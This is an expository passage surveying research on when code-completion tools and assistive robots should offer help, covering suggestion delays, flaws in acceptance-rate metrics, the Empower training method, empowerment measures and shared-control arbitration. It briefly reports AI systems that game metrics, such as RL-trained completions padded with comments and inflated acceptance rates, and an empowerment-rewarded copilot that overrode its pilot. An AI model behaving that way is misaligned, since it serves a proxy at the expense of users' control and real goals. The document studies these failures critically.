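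An editor can also wait for a longer pause in typing before it suggests code. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, first had their tool respond to every keystroke, then after a fixed delay of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds depending on the day, and finally after a delay that adapted to the user. The adaptive delay was 0.8 to 1.4 seconds while someone was writing new code and 1.0 to 1.6 seconds while they were debugging, and it got shorter when they accepted more suggestions.

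| Delay | Suggestions | Accepted | Dismissed within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Fixed | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

Nobody can read and judge a line of code in 0.3 seconds, so the last column probably shows suggestions that appeared just as the programmer resumed typing. A pause of about a second is longer than almost all gaps between keystrokes in ordinary typing, and waiting that long prevented most of these cases.

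The case for adapting the delay is weaker. All nine programmers used the three versions in the same order, so some of the later improvement could have come from the programmers getting used to the tool. The versions also ran for different lengths of time, so we can't tell from the table whether people accepted more or less code per day.

### Waiting for one more letter

These filters evaluate each suggestion separately and don't account for the chance that the next keystroke might make a much better one possible. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach an autocomplete system to choose between suggesting a word and waiting for the next letter.

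Chitnis and colleagues show when waiting should help. Suppose someone has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". A correct suggestion now would save two letters. Waiting for the next letter would show which word they want, but leave only one letter to save. The researchers measure everything in the time it takes to write one letter, and subtract a fixed amount for looking at a suggestion plus an amount for each letter the person has to read.

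If reading a letter takes 0.4 times as long as writing one, and the fixed amount is 0.12, suggesting a word now is worth 0.08 under a policy that considers only the present step. A policy that plans ahead also includes the chance to make a second suggestion if the first is wrong. Under that policy, suggesting now is worth 0.33 and waiting is worth 0.48, so it waits. If reading a letter takes 0.08 times as long as writing one, suggesting now is worth 1.14 and waiting is worth 0.81, so the policy makes the suggestion.

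The second case was closer to reality. Nine people typed 42 sentences with and without suggestions. A correct suggestion slowed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, and longer suggestions didn't slow people down more. When the researchers used these figures in their simulation, the best rule for saving time was to always show the top suggestion, however unlikely it was. Even with their original, higher estimates, the difference between the best trained policy and a simple confidence threshold was within the margin of error (9.37 versus 9.27).

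This doesn't mean code editors should always show a suggestion. The participants were copying sentences they were given, so a wrong word couldn't distract them from working out what to write. A single familiar word also takes far less time to check than several lines of code. If checking takes 3 seconds instead of 50 milliseconds, waiting more often may well be worthwhile. Chitnis and colleagues point to earlier research in which people disliked constant suggestions, and recommend that future work aim for satisfaction instead of typing speed alone.

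### Why acceptance is a poor measure of intent

All the code filters above learn from acceptance or use it to measure success, but acceptance has several faults as a signal of what the programmer wants.

Short suggestions are easier to get right. Suppose a model could suggest the next three lines of a function, and each line has an independent 80% chance of being correct. A programmer who accepts only fully correct suggestions would accept the first line alone 80% of the time, but all three together only 51% of the time. A system that maximizes the acceptance rate would therefore show one line, even though the three-line suggestion would yield an average of 1.5 accepted lines instead of 0.8.

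Mozannar and colleagues found this bias in a model trained to predict acceptance. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions, gave the model the description and the first few lines of each solution, and had it score every possible length of the remaining code. All the candidates were correct, so the complete solution would have been the most useful. But for more than 60 problems, the highest score went to a fragment from the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it went to a single token, which is a word or part of one. The model had learned from real Copilot suggestions, so it may partly reflect the lengths Copilot tended to show. (Choosing the right place for a suggestion to end is a separate problem, which "Training a model to stop where the user has to decide" takes up.)

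People also accept code that they then change. Hutchison, Applebaum and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, measured this with Clover, a completion tool that suggests one line at a time. They gave it to 55 students in an introductory Java course, who had an hour to solve one problem. On average, a student pressed Tab and left the line alone 17.1 times, pressed Tab and immediately edited the line 17.7 times, and pressed Tab and immediately deleted it 0.6 times. Counting only Tab presses would give about 35 acceptances per student, about half of them for lines the student immediately changed or deleted. These counts varied greatly between students.

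Some of that editing is sensible. A student might accept a line because it is quicker to fix than to type. But the editor has to wait for the edit before it can use the text to infer what the student wanted.

Clover also tested whether students were paying attention by occasionally suggesting code that deliberately didn't fit, such as `count--`, which lowers a counter, when the student needed `count++`, which raises it. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also accepted more of these planted errors, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since a student who presses Tab every time will accept every planted error. Still, the test shows that students can have a high acceptance rate because they aren't reading the suggestions, and counting every acceptance as a success would miss this.

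The harm to the students' work was less clear. Accepting planted errors was only weakly correlated with how many tests the finished program passed (−0.17), perhaps because students found the errors when they ran the code. The study covered one class working on one problem, and experienced programmers may read more carefully.

A rejection is ambiguous too, because the programmer may have read the suggestion, taken an idea from it and typed their own version. Clover found that students sometimes typed out a suggestion instead of pressing Tab, which a simpler tool might log as a rejection.

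### Counting the code that stays

GitHub came to doubt acceptance rate for similar reasons. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company built the original Copilot to maximize acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many suggested characters people accept and keep. A new completion model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, and cut latency by 35%.

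Counting retained characters rewards longer suggestions and penalizes text that the programmer accepts and then deletes. But training can favor length for its own sake. An early version of GitHub's model, trained by reinforcement learning, produced completions that were too long and padded with comments, so the company had to add penalties for unnecessary comments. Programmers may leave a harmless comment because deleting it takes effort.

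The time limit also matters. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft teams, counts the characters that remain 30 seconds and 5 minutes after acceptance. These counts would catch most of the immediate edits in the Clover study, but not a planted `count--` that a student first noticed when the program failed ten minutes later.

### Teaching a model to suggest nothing

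In 2025, GitHub introduced next edit suggestions, which propose changes near the cursor as well as new text at the cursor. This made restraint more important, because a suggestion can now interfere with existing code. GitHub first trained the model on changes that developers had submitted for review. That model was so cautious that it often did nothing, and it performed worse than an ordinary language model. Finished changes don't show the order of the edits, what people abandoned, or when the right choice was to leave the code alone. GitHub then switched to training on recordings of volunteers at work.

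The first model suggested edits too readily for some users. GitHub added more training examples in which the correct response was no edit, and adjusted the thresholds for showing a suggestion. It also used reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the judge, which let GitHub define what makes a suggestion bad. The table compares each release with the version it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two changes, assuming that the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that people accept.

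| 2025 release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Total accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The May model showed almost a fifth fewer suggestions, and people accepted about as many as before, which is good evidence that the suggestions it withheld were mostly ones nobody wanted. The November release's acceptance rate rose even more, but people seem to have accepted slightly fewer suggestions overall. Without figures for retained characters, it isn't clear whether they got less help or the same amount from fewer suggestions.

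By November 2026, the Microsoft teams had combined completion and next edits in one model. They write that a correct edit can still be unwanted, and found that models did better with real users when the training data allowed for making no edit in ambiguous cases. In one test, they replay moments when programmers accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion and measure how often a new model stays silent in each group. Silence is probably right where people had rejected the suggestion and probably a missed chance where they had accepted it. An acceptance rate alone can't distinguish these cases because it ignores the moments when the model showed nothing.

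The teams also changed what the editor does after a programmer ignores a suggestion. Previously, the editor could show the same suggestion again after the programmer had typed past it. When the editor stopped showing these repeats, dismissals fell by 22.4% with no change to the model. Typing past a suggestion is weak evidence that it is wrong, since the programmer may not have looked at it, but it is usually reason enough not to show it again a moment later.

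Dismissals fell by 10% with the combined model and its new editor settings, but the drop was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. The estimates for retained characters were slightly lower, which could also be chance. As with the JetBrains filter, fewer interruptions may have come with somewhat less help.

### Letting users choose how eager the editor is

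Some of GitHub's users complained that next edit suggestions were too eager, while others wanted them to appear immediately and continuously. GitHub at first looked for a default that suited most people. Cognition, which owns the code editor Windsurf, instead lets each user choose a level of "aggression". Cognition says in *Windsurf Tab v2* that some users called a model too aggressive while others found the same model not bold enough.

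In Windsurf, aggression mostly means how much the model tries to change. Cognition points out that a company can inflate its acceptance rate by showing suggestions only when the model is very confident. It kept the frequency of predictions constant and trained the model to predict more code each time. The company reports 54% more characters per prediction on average with no drop in the acceptance rate, and 25% to 75% more accepted code once users can choose their level of aggression. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, and it doesn't say in the post how many people took part in the tests or how much of the code they kept.

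The post also gives an example of misread intent. Language models learn to write code that runs, so when a programmer has typed only `def`, the model may suggest code that just makes the file run again. But the file is broken because the programmer hasn't finished typing, and the suggestion may have little to do with the function they were about to write.

A setting like this is a practical way for users to state preferences that the editor can't measure. Someone who hates interruptions has a higher P* than the timings alone suggest, and they can tell the editor so once instead of rejecting hundreds of suggestions. LookOut's users could set its thresholds for the same reason. But a fixed level doesn't adjust when someone wants bold suggestions while writing routine tests and none while tracking down a bug. De Moor and colleagues also argue that most people expect a tool to work without adjustment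 and to adapt to them. GitHub is exploring ways to adapt to each developer based on which suggestions they accept, dismiss and ignore. The two approaches would work well together, with the user's chosen level as the starting point.

### Offers after a commit

An offer to review or rewrite code demands more attention than ghost text, so its timing probably matters more. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested such offers at JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers used an assistant in their normal work for five days, and it made 229 unprompted offers to improve their code. The offers came when a developer gave the AI a vague instruction, declined one of its edits, or committed changes, which means saving a finished piece of work to the project's history.

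| Moment of the offer | Offers | Engaged | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After a vague instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After declining an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Developers commit code anyway, and a commit shows that they have finished something and may be ready to review it. One participant said they were still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code. But a developer who has just declined an AI edit probably has a clear idea of what to do next, and one participant compared the follow-up offer to an advertisement. These rates stayed fairly stable over the five days, so unfamiliarity with the tool doesn't fully explain the poor reception.

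The assistant offered different things at each point, though, so timing may not explain all of the difference. It offered to review the changes after a commit, but after the developer declined an AI's edit, it offered an explanation or an alternative from that same AI. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to make the same offer at randomly chosen moments.

Kuo and colleagues also report that developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to code from the unprompted offers, compared with 101.4 seconds for code they had requested. They take this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand. But the requested suggestions may have taken longer partly because 42% of them were example snippets that the developer had to adapt, compared with 15% of the unprompted ones. Most of the others were patches ready to apply. People who ask for help may also have harder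 problems. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable.

The study supports saving a code review until after the commit if waiting does little harm. It is a poor guide for a helper that suspects the developer has misunderstood the task. By the time the developer commits the code, the misunderstanding may have affected hours of work, and Gulati and colleagues' experiments with agents suggest that clarifying a goal loses most of its value early on.

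## Training a model to stop where the user has to decide

The filters in the previous section only decide whether to show a suggestion, so they can't do much about one that is right for three lines and wrong in the fourth. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) starts from that case, in which a programmer accepts a large block of code and then has to fix the one assumption it got wrong. The paper's method, Empower, trains a completion model to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has to make a choice. In `load_users`, the model might write the line of documentation and leave the import to the programmer.

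### Measuring a person's influence

*Empowerment* is a measure of how strongly a person's actions influence what happens later. It uses *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

```
I(action; future) = entropy of the action
                    − entropy of the action once the future is known
```

Suppose someone faces four doors to four different rooms and is equally likely to try any of them. The room they end up in shows which door they chose, so the mutual information between door and room is 2 bits. If every door leads to the same room, the mutual information is zero, because the choice doesn't affect where they end up. Klyubin and colleagues originally defined empowerment in 2005 as the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce.

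A helper can unlock doors without knowing which room the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested this idea on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and only a robot can move them. One robot inferred the person's goal from their moves, and another moved blocks to increase the number of situations the person could reach. These are the results of 100 trials with the person trapped in the center:

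| Robot's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the robot had put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then stood next to it and waited, so the robot got no more evidence and neither made progress again. A helper that relies on the user's next action can get stuck like this after its own mistake.

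Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with help from a copilot program. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that was also rewarded for a rough measure of empowerment. When the researchers gave that reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, presumably because a craft has few places to go once it has landed.

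In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) switched to *effective empowerment*, the influence people have when they act as they normally do. It is easier to estimate because it only requires examples of their behavior. They proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on people's average reward if their goals are spread evenly over every possible state of the world. That is a strong condition, since people want very few of the states that a kitchen or a program could be in.

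In the cooking game Overcooked, Myers and colleagues' helper waited for a simulated cook to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. They didn't test the helper with real people. They warn that empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. For example, having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of vacation, but a helper shouldn't try to prevent them from having the child.

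### How Empower picks a stopping point

For a programmer at a keyboard, the action is the next token and the future is the text that follows. Mutual information can't be larger than the entropy of the action:

```
I(next token; future text) = H(next token) − H(next token | future text)
                           ≤ H(next token)
```

H is the entropy given the code so far. If the next token is 98% certain and there is only one alternative, its entropy is 0.14 bits, so typing it gives the programmer at most 0.14 bits of influence. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the assistant should write such tokens itself. The programmer's next action then comes where there is more to choose.

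To make a training example, they proceed as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate the probability of each token that follows, given the code before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together and keep the longest continuation whose product stays above 2^(−η).
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation after the cut.

The number η (eta) is a budget of uncertainty, in bits. Suppose the four tokens after the cut have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.5:

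| Token | Probability | Product so far | Bits used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Fourth | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.15 |

At η = 0.32 the cut-off is about 0.80, so the example ends after the third token. At η = 4 the cut-off is 0.0625, so the example includes the fourth token and could still fit two more 50/50 choices. By Horvitz's threshold, an 80% cut-off makes sense if a wrong continuation does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and a 6.25% cut-off makes sense if the harm is only a fifteenth of the good.

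Because the budget covers the whole continuation, the stopping point isn't always where the user has to decide. If every token is 98% likely, the 0.32-bit budget runs out after ten tokens, possibly in the middle of routine code.

The researchers apply the cut-off only when they prepare the training data. After training, the assistant writes until it predicts that it should stop. The model that estimates the probabilities is given only the code, not the problem description, so details that depend on what the programmer is trying to build tend to look uncertain.

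### Tests with a simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues trained three small open models with η = 0.32 and tested them on 554 competitive programming problems. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, simulated the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then added up to 10 tokens of its own.

The researchers compared Empower with the untrained assistant, with and without a limit on the length of its suggestions. They also trained versions of the assistant on the same programs, using continuations of 10 tokens, 20 tokens or a random length.

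Besides counting solved problems, they used a *discounted pass rate*, which also takes account of the programmer's effort. A wrong program scores 0, and a correct one scores:

```
0.999 ^ (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)
```

A programmer who solves a problem after reading 400 suggested tokens and writing 200 scores 0.87. One who writes only 100 but has to read 1,400 scores 0.83. The formula assumes that writing a token takes five times as much effort as reading one. These are the results for one of the three assistants, Llama-3.1-8B:

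| Version | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted | Discounted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 67.0% | 0.150 |
| Untrained | 6.4% | 38.3% | 0.055 |
| Untrained, 10-token limit | 6.4% | 64.9% | 0.057 |
| Trained on the next 10 tokens | 6.2% | 26.8% | 0.053 |
| Trained on the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% | 0.057 |

Training on fixed lengths of the same programs didn't produce a similar gain, which suggests that the choice of stopping point matters. The discounted rates mostly follow the number of problems solved, since the penalty for effort is mild.

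The advantage was less consistent when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the programmer. The Llama assistant solved 28.2% of the problems with Empower, compared with 17.0% for the best alternative. But another assistant, Qwen3-8B, solved 21.8% with Empower and 19.8% when it was untrained and limited to 10-token suggestions, a difference about as large as the standard error. Acceptance rates would again have been a poor guide to which assistant helped more. The simulated programmer accepted 54% of the untrained Llama's 10-token suggestions and only 32% of Empower's, but solved far fewer problems with the untrained Llama.

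Ellis and colleagues report in their abstract an average gain in success of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. Their detailed results with Gemma as the programmer show an average gain of about 117% over the version trained on 20 tokens. The abstract on the ICML 2026 page for *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* omits the 192% figure.

The method is meant to learn from text that people wrote, but in these experiments a language model wrote the training programs, and the same model later played the programmer. Empower therefore learned the habits of the simulated programmer it would assist, which would be harder with real users. The fixed-length versions had the same advantage, so this doesn't explain why Empower did better. No baseline had the simulated programmer working alone, so the tests rank the assistants but don't show that any of them is better than no assistant.

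### What 18 programmers preferred

Eighteen people then tried Empower in an editor. Each worked on one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks across a grid with patches of lava. They worked for 25 minutes without help, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training and with a 20-token limit.

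| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Participants preferred Empower 14 to 4, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.240). Seventeen of the 18 said they had to delete Empower's work less often.

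This study used η = 4 instead of 0.32 because people in a pilot study tended to prefer that setting. With η = 4, an assistant can learn to keep writing past several even choices without stopping, as in the worked example. The evidence for stopping at the first real choice therefore comes only from the simulations.

The untrained model's suggestions were also almost twice as long as Empower's and far more frequent. People may have liked where Empower stopped, or they may just have liked having about a third as much text to read. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing Empower with an assistant whose suggestions are just as short and rare but stop at arbitrary points.

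It isn't clear that Empower contributed more text than the untrained model. On these figures, people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, the untrained model contributed more than twice as much text, even after subtracting what people deleted. It probably contributed less than this estimate, since people tend to accept shorter suggestions.

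The participants had also spent 25 minutes on the same problem, so most of them probably knew what they wanted to write. An assistant that leaves decisions to the user suits people in that position, but someone who has just opened the problem might prefer to see a whole approach.

### Unpredictable and important are different things

The inequality behind Empower shows that predictable text gives the programmer little influence, but not that unpredictable text gives them a lot. If four names for the list in `load_users` are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, twice that of an even choice between a file and a database, and at η = 0.32 the assistant would learn to stop before the name. The name does influence the future in a sense, because it reappears on every later line that uses the list. But the measure doesn't account for the fact that the program does the same thing under all four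 names.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves how far empowerment can diverge from what people want. In one example, a person has three moves, four possible goals and a board of seven switches that are useless for every goal. One robot keeps the switches working but blocks all the goals. At each move the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Another robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. That leaves 13 histories (one of four goals at one of three moves, or no goal at all), or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment would therefore keep the switches working and block the goals.

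They also define *goal revelation*, the mutual information between the person's goal and what then happens. It is zero with the first robot and 2 bits with the second, which is the maximum for four goals. Goal revelation is closer to what a helper needs when deciding whether to wait, because it measures how much the user's behavior shows about their intent. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behavior, watching can't reveal more than one bit. Even in simulated environments with no useless switches, the situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation only 58% of the time.

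Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply their result to AvE and to the method of Myers and colleagues. The danger is smaller for Empower because the programmer can always type something else, so Empower can't block anyone's goal and, at worst, keeps stopping at trivial names.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose measuring a person's power by how well they could achieve each of many possible goals. Useless switches would add nothing to that score, but the helper would need a model of how the person behaves, which Empower doesn't need.

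The opposite mistake is probably more harmful. Suppose a programmer is writing a function to remove inactive users. In 95% of similar programs the function permanently deletes their records, and in 5% it only marks them as inactive. Permanent deletion uses 0.07 bits of the budget, so Empower would learn to write it without stopping. A programmer who wanted to keep the records would have to notice the deletion in code that otherwise looks routine. Empower's cut-off depends only on how often a guess is right, whereas Horvitz's threshold would also rise with the harm of a wrong guess.

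There is some evidence that uncertainty and importance tend to occur together. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) report in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* that moments of high empowerment in text games and web tasks are often pivotal. But they measured the empowerment of AI agents acting on their own, not of people with a helper.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, came closer to testing the assumption for code. In 3 million interactions with a completion tool, 61% of suggestions were nearly right, meaning that users accepted and then edited them, or rejected them and typed something more than 80% similar. The researchers at Tencent therefore trained models to leave a placeholder at the uncertain spot and carry on writing. The user can then press Tab to reach the gap and fill it in.

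A placeholder is worthwhile when the model's confidence in its best guess is below 1 − f/c, where f is the effort of filling in a placeholder and c is the effort of correcting an error. If correcting an error takes four times as much effort as filling in a placeholder, the model should leave a placeholder whenever it is less than 75% sure.

Annotators checked 523 examples to confirm that each gap was necessary, and the text in those gaps was much less predictable than the text around it. This supports Empower's assumption, though the candidates were places where a model's guess had differed from the user's code, so some uncertainty was likely. But when Zhu and colleagues put a placeholder wherever entropy passed a fixed threshold, they found no net benefit, because the misplaced gaps canceled out the useful ones. Models trained on users' edits did better, which suggests that people's corrections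 contain information about which uncertainties matter. Empower uses its fixed threshold to select training examples, not to edit finished suggestions, so the placeholder result doesn't directly refute it.

In a live comparison covering 1.8 million interactions, placeholders reduced the time spent reading and editing from 3.3 to 2.3 seconds per completion, although the completions were slightly longer. A placeholder works well for a separator or a loop limit, where the code after the gap stays the same whatever the user chooses. The model still has to stop when everything afterwards depends on the choice, as with a file or a database.

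### What Empower gains and loses by ignoring intent

Empower never represents what the user wants, so it needs no list of possible goals, no estimate of the user's rationality and no record of which suggestions the user accepted. Without a list, there is no risk of omitting the user's true goal, such as writing a `load_users` function that calls a web service.

The assistant's predictions still respond to evidence of what the programmer wants. Before the programmer types an import, neither version of `load_users` is likely enough to pass an 80% cut-off. In the earlier example, `import csv` made the file version 86% likely, so the assistant could write the first line that nearly all file-reading functions share. This is a kind of inference, but the assistant never states the goal it infers, so the programmer can't see or correct it, and the assistant can't ask about it.

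It also can't distinguish a user who is deciding from one who is stuck. A programmer who can't remember how to open a database connection gets help only up to the line that opens it.

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower only on competitive programming problems, but they expect the approach to extend to agents. Such an agent would take an action whenever the user would predictably take it. Predictability is a weak basis for acting, because people often want a say even in predictable actions. For example, someone who orders the same groceries every Friday may still want to approve the order.

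An agent that shares its surroundings with other people can also raise one person's empowerment by lowering someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find one. In the paper's simulations, a bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of randomly generated grid worlds, depending on what the assistant could do and what it was trained to maximize.

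## Sharing control of a robot with its user

Suppose someone with limited use of their hands is using a joystick to steer a robot arm toward a cup on a table that also holds a fork and three other objects. The arm can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, but the joystick has only two axes, so the person controls some of these movements at a time and presses a button to switch to others. The robot could bring its hand to the cup more smoothly if it had identified the target, but it has to infer the target from the joystick input while the arm is moving.

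A robot can yield by degrees, adding a little of its own movement to each of the person's commands, whereas a code editor either shows a suggestion or holds it back. *Shared autonomy* means controlling a machine by combining a person's input with the machine's own help, and *arbitration* is the rule that sets how much control each has. Waiting also works differently for a robot, because a person who is steering gives it new evidence of what they want many times a second.

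That evidence can be poor. People with more severe impairments are limited to simpler controls, such as a tube they sip and puff on or a few switches in a headrest. Gopinath (2022) notes that the mechanical limits of these devices and the person's difficulty in moving can make the commands sparse and noisy. The robot therefore tends to get less evidence from people who need more help.

### Blending the two commands

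*Policy blending* is a common way to describe arbitration, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, used to bring many earlier designs under one formula:

```
command to the arm = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command
```

At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the robot does. α usually grows with the robot's confidence in the goal it has inferred. Some robots take over completely once they are close enough to a target, while others cap α.

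Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, used a rule of the second kind. With *n* objects on the table, the robot gives no help until the most likely object's probability exceeds 1.2/*n*. α then rises linearly, reaching its maximum of 0.7 at a probability of 1.4/*n*. With five objects, help starts at 24% and stops growing at 28%.

Suppose the cup is ahead and to the left, and the robot would move toward it at 6 cm per second forward and 8 cm per second left. The person pushes straight forward at 10 cm per second:

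| Probability of the cup | α | Arm moves forward | Arm moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 10 cm/s | 0 |
| 26% | 0.35 | 8.6 cm/s | 2.8 cm/s |
| 28% or more | 0.7 | 7.2 cm/s | 5.6 cm/s |

The last row helps a person who wants the cup. But if the person wants the fork, which is on the right, and pushes right at 10 cm per second while α is still 0.7, the arm moves forward at 4.2 cm per second and *left* at 2.6. It keeps going left until the robot lowers its estimate for the cup.

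A threshold of 28% seems low, since the robot gives its maximum help even when the cup is probably not the target. By Horvitz's formula, that makes sense only if the harm from wrong help is less than about 40% of the benefit from right help. This may well be true when the person can steer against the robot and it changes its estimate within a fraction of a second, but it's less likely near a full glass of water.

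Dragan and Srinivasa had already tested what happens when the robot is wrong in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012). Eight students controlled a robot called HERB by moving their own arms in front of a camera system, and had to reach for the farther of two objects. The robot also aimed for that object on half the tasks, but on the rest it aimed for whichever object was closer, which at first was the wrong one. Each student did every task with a timid robot, which never took control away completely, and with an aggressive one, which took over as soon as its confidence passed a minimum.

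A wrong plan added about 30 seconds to a task, and the aggressive mode was about 19 seconds slower than the timid one on average. That average depends on the experimenters' decision to make the robot wrong half the time. When the plan was right and the reach was hard, every student was faster with the aggressive mode and preferred it. They clearly preferred the timid mode when the plan was wrong. On easy tasks with a right plan, the two modes took about the same time, and some students chose the timid one because they felt more in control.

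Preferences mostly followed the times, with a correlation of 0.66, but some students had stronger preferences than the difference in seconds would suggest. After they saw the aggressive robot make a mistake, they no longer trusted it, and they couldn't tell from its movement whether it was heading for the right object this time. A helper's mistake can make its later help less valuable, even when that help is correct.

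In their 2013 article, Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from a user study that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the particular user. One way to account for differences between users is to let them set the rule themselves. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, had 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how a robot arm shared control with them. All 17 settled on a setting. Each person judged what a good setting was, so the researchers didn't have to define it. Users of Windsurf later made a similar choice about how bold its suggestions should be.

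### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that has to pick a likely goal before it helps will do nothing while several goals are equally likely. But one movement can serve several goals. If all the objects are on the far side of the table, the robot can start moving forward without knowing which one the person wants.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) presents a method that does this. For each possible goal, the robot works out how much of the task would remain if it made a given movement now and did the rest perfectly. It then averages these amounts, weighted by the probability of each goal, and chooses the movement with the lowest average:

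```
expected remaining cost of a movement =
    sum over goals of
    P(goal) × remaining cost for that goal after the movement
```

Here is an invented case with two objects. Both are 40 cm in front of the robot's hand, one of them 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, so each is 50 cm away. The robot can stay where it is, move 10 cm straight ahead, or move 10 cm directly toward the left object:

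| Movement | Distance left to the left object | Distance left to the right object | Average if both are equally likely | Average if the left is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 50 cm | 50 cm | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| Straight ahead | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm |
| Toward the left object | 40 cm | 48.2 cm | 44.1 cm | 41.6 cm |

Going straight ahead is the best of the three options until the left object is about 70% likely. A real arm can move in any direction, so it would curve gradually to the left as the probability rose. The reasoning is the same as for making the dough before choosing the pie filling.

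The name comes from a shortcut in the calculation, which is to assume that the robot will know the goal from the next moment on, as if it had hindsight. The assumption is false, but without it the robot would have to plan for everything it might learn later, which is usually too slow to compute. The drawback is that the robot never moves or asks a question in order to learn something. The researchers considered this acceptable because they expected frequent questions to frustrate people, and because people keep steering anyway, which gives the robot evidence of their goal.

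The robot uses the exponential model to update its probabilities from the user's joystick input alone. Like CLIPS, it doesn't count its own actions as evidence of the user's goal.

Ten people compared this method with blending. All had some experience with robotics, and nine were men. They used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each system. The blending system measured its confidence by the distance to the nearest grasping position and gave no help beyond a certain distance, while the hindsight system helped from the start.

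People finished faster with the hindsight system (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they didn't like it more. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much they wanted to use it at 4.1, compared with 4.9 for blending. When asked which system they preferred, from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight, they gave an average answer of 2.9. These differences in preference could be due to chance, but the researchers had expected people to prefer the faster system, and there was no sign that they did.

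The participants knew that the hindsight system was quicker, but they felt less in control of it. Some said that it moved in unexpected ways that they had to correct for, and one complained that it seemed to have a mind of its own. Another disliked it at first but came to prefer it slightly with practice, so a longer study might have produced different results. Hindsight optimization also doesn't account for all of the speed difference, because a blending system that measured confidence by probability instead of distance, as Gopinath and Argall's does, could have started helping earlier too.

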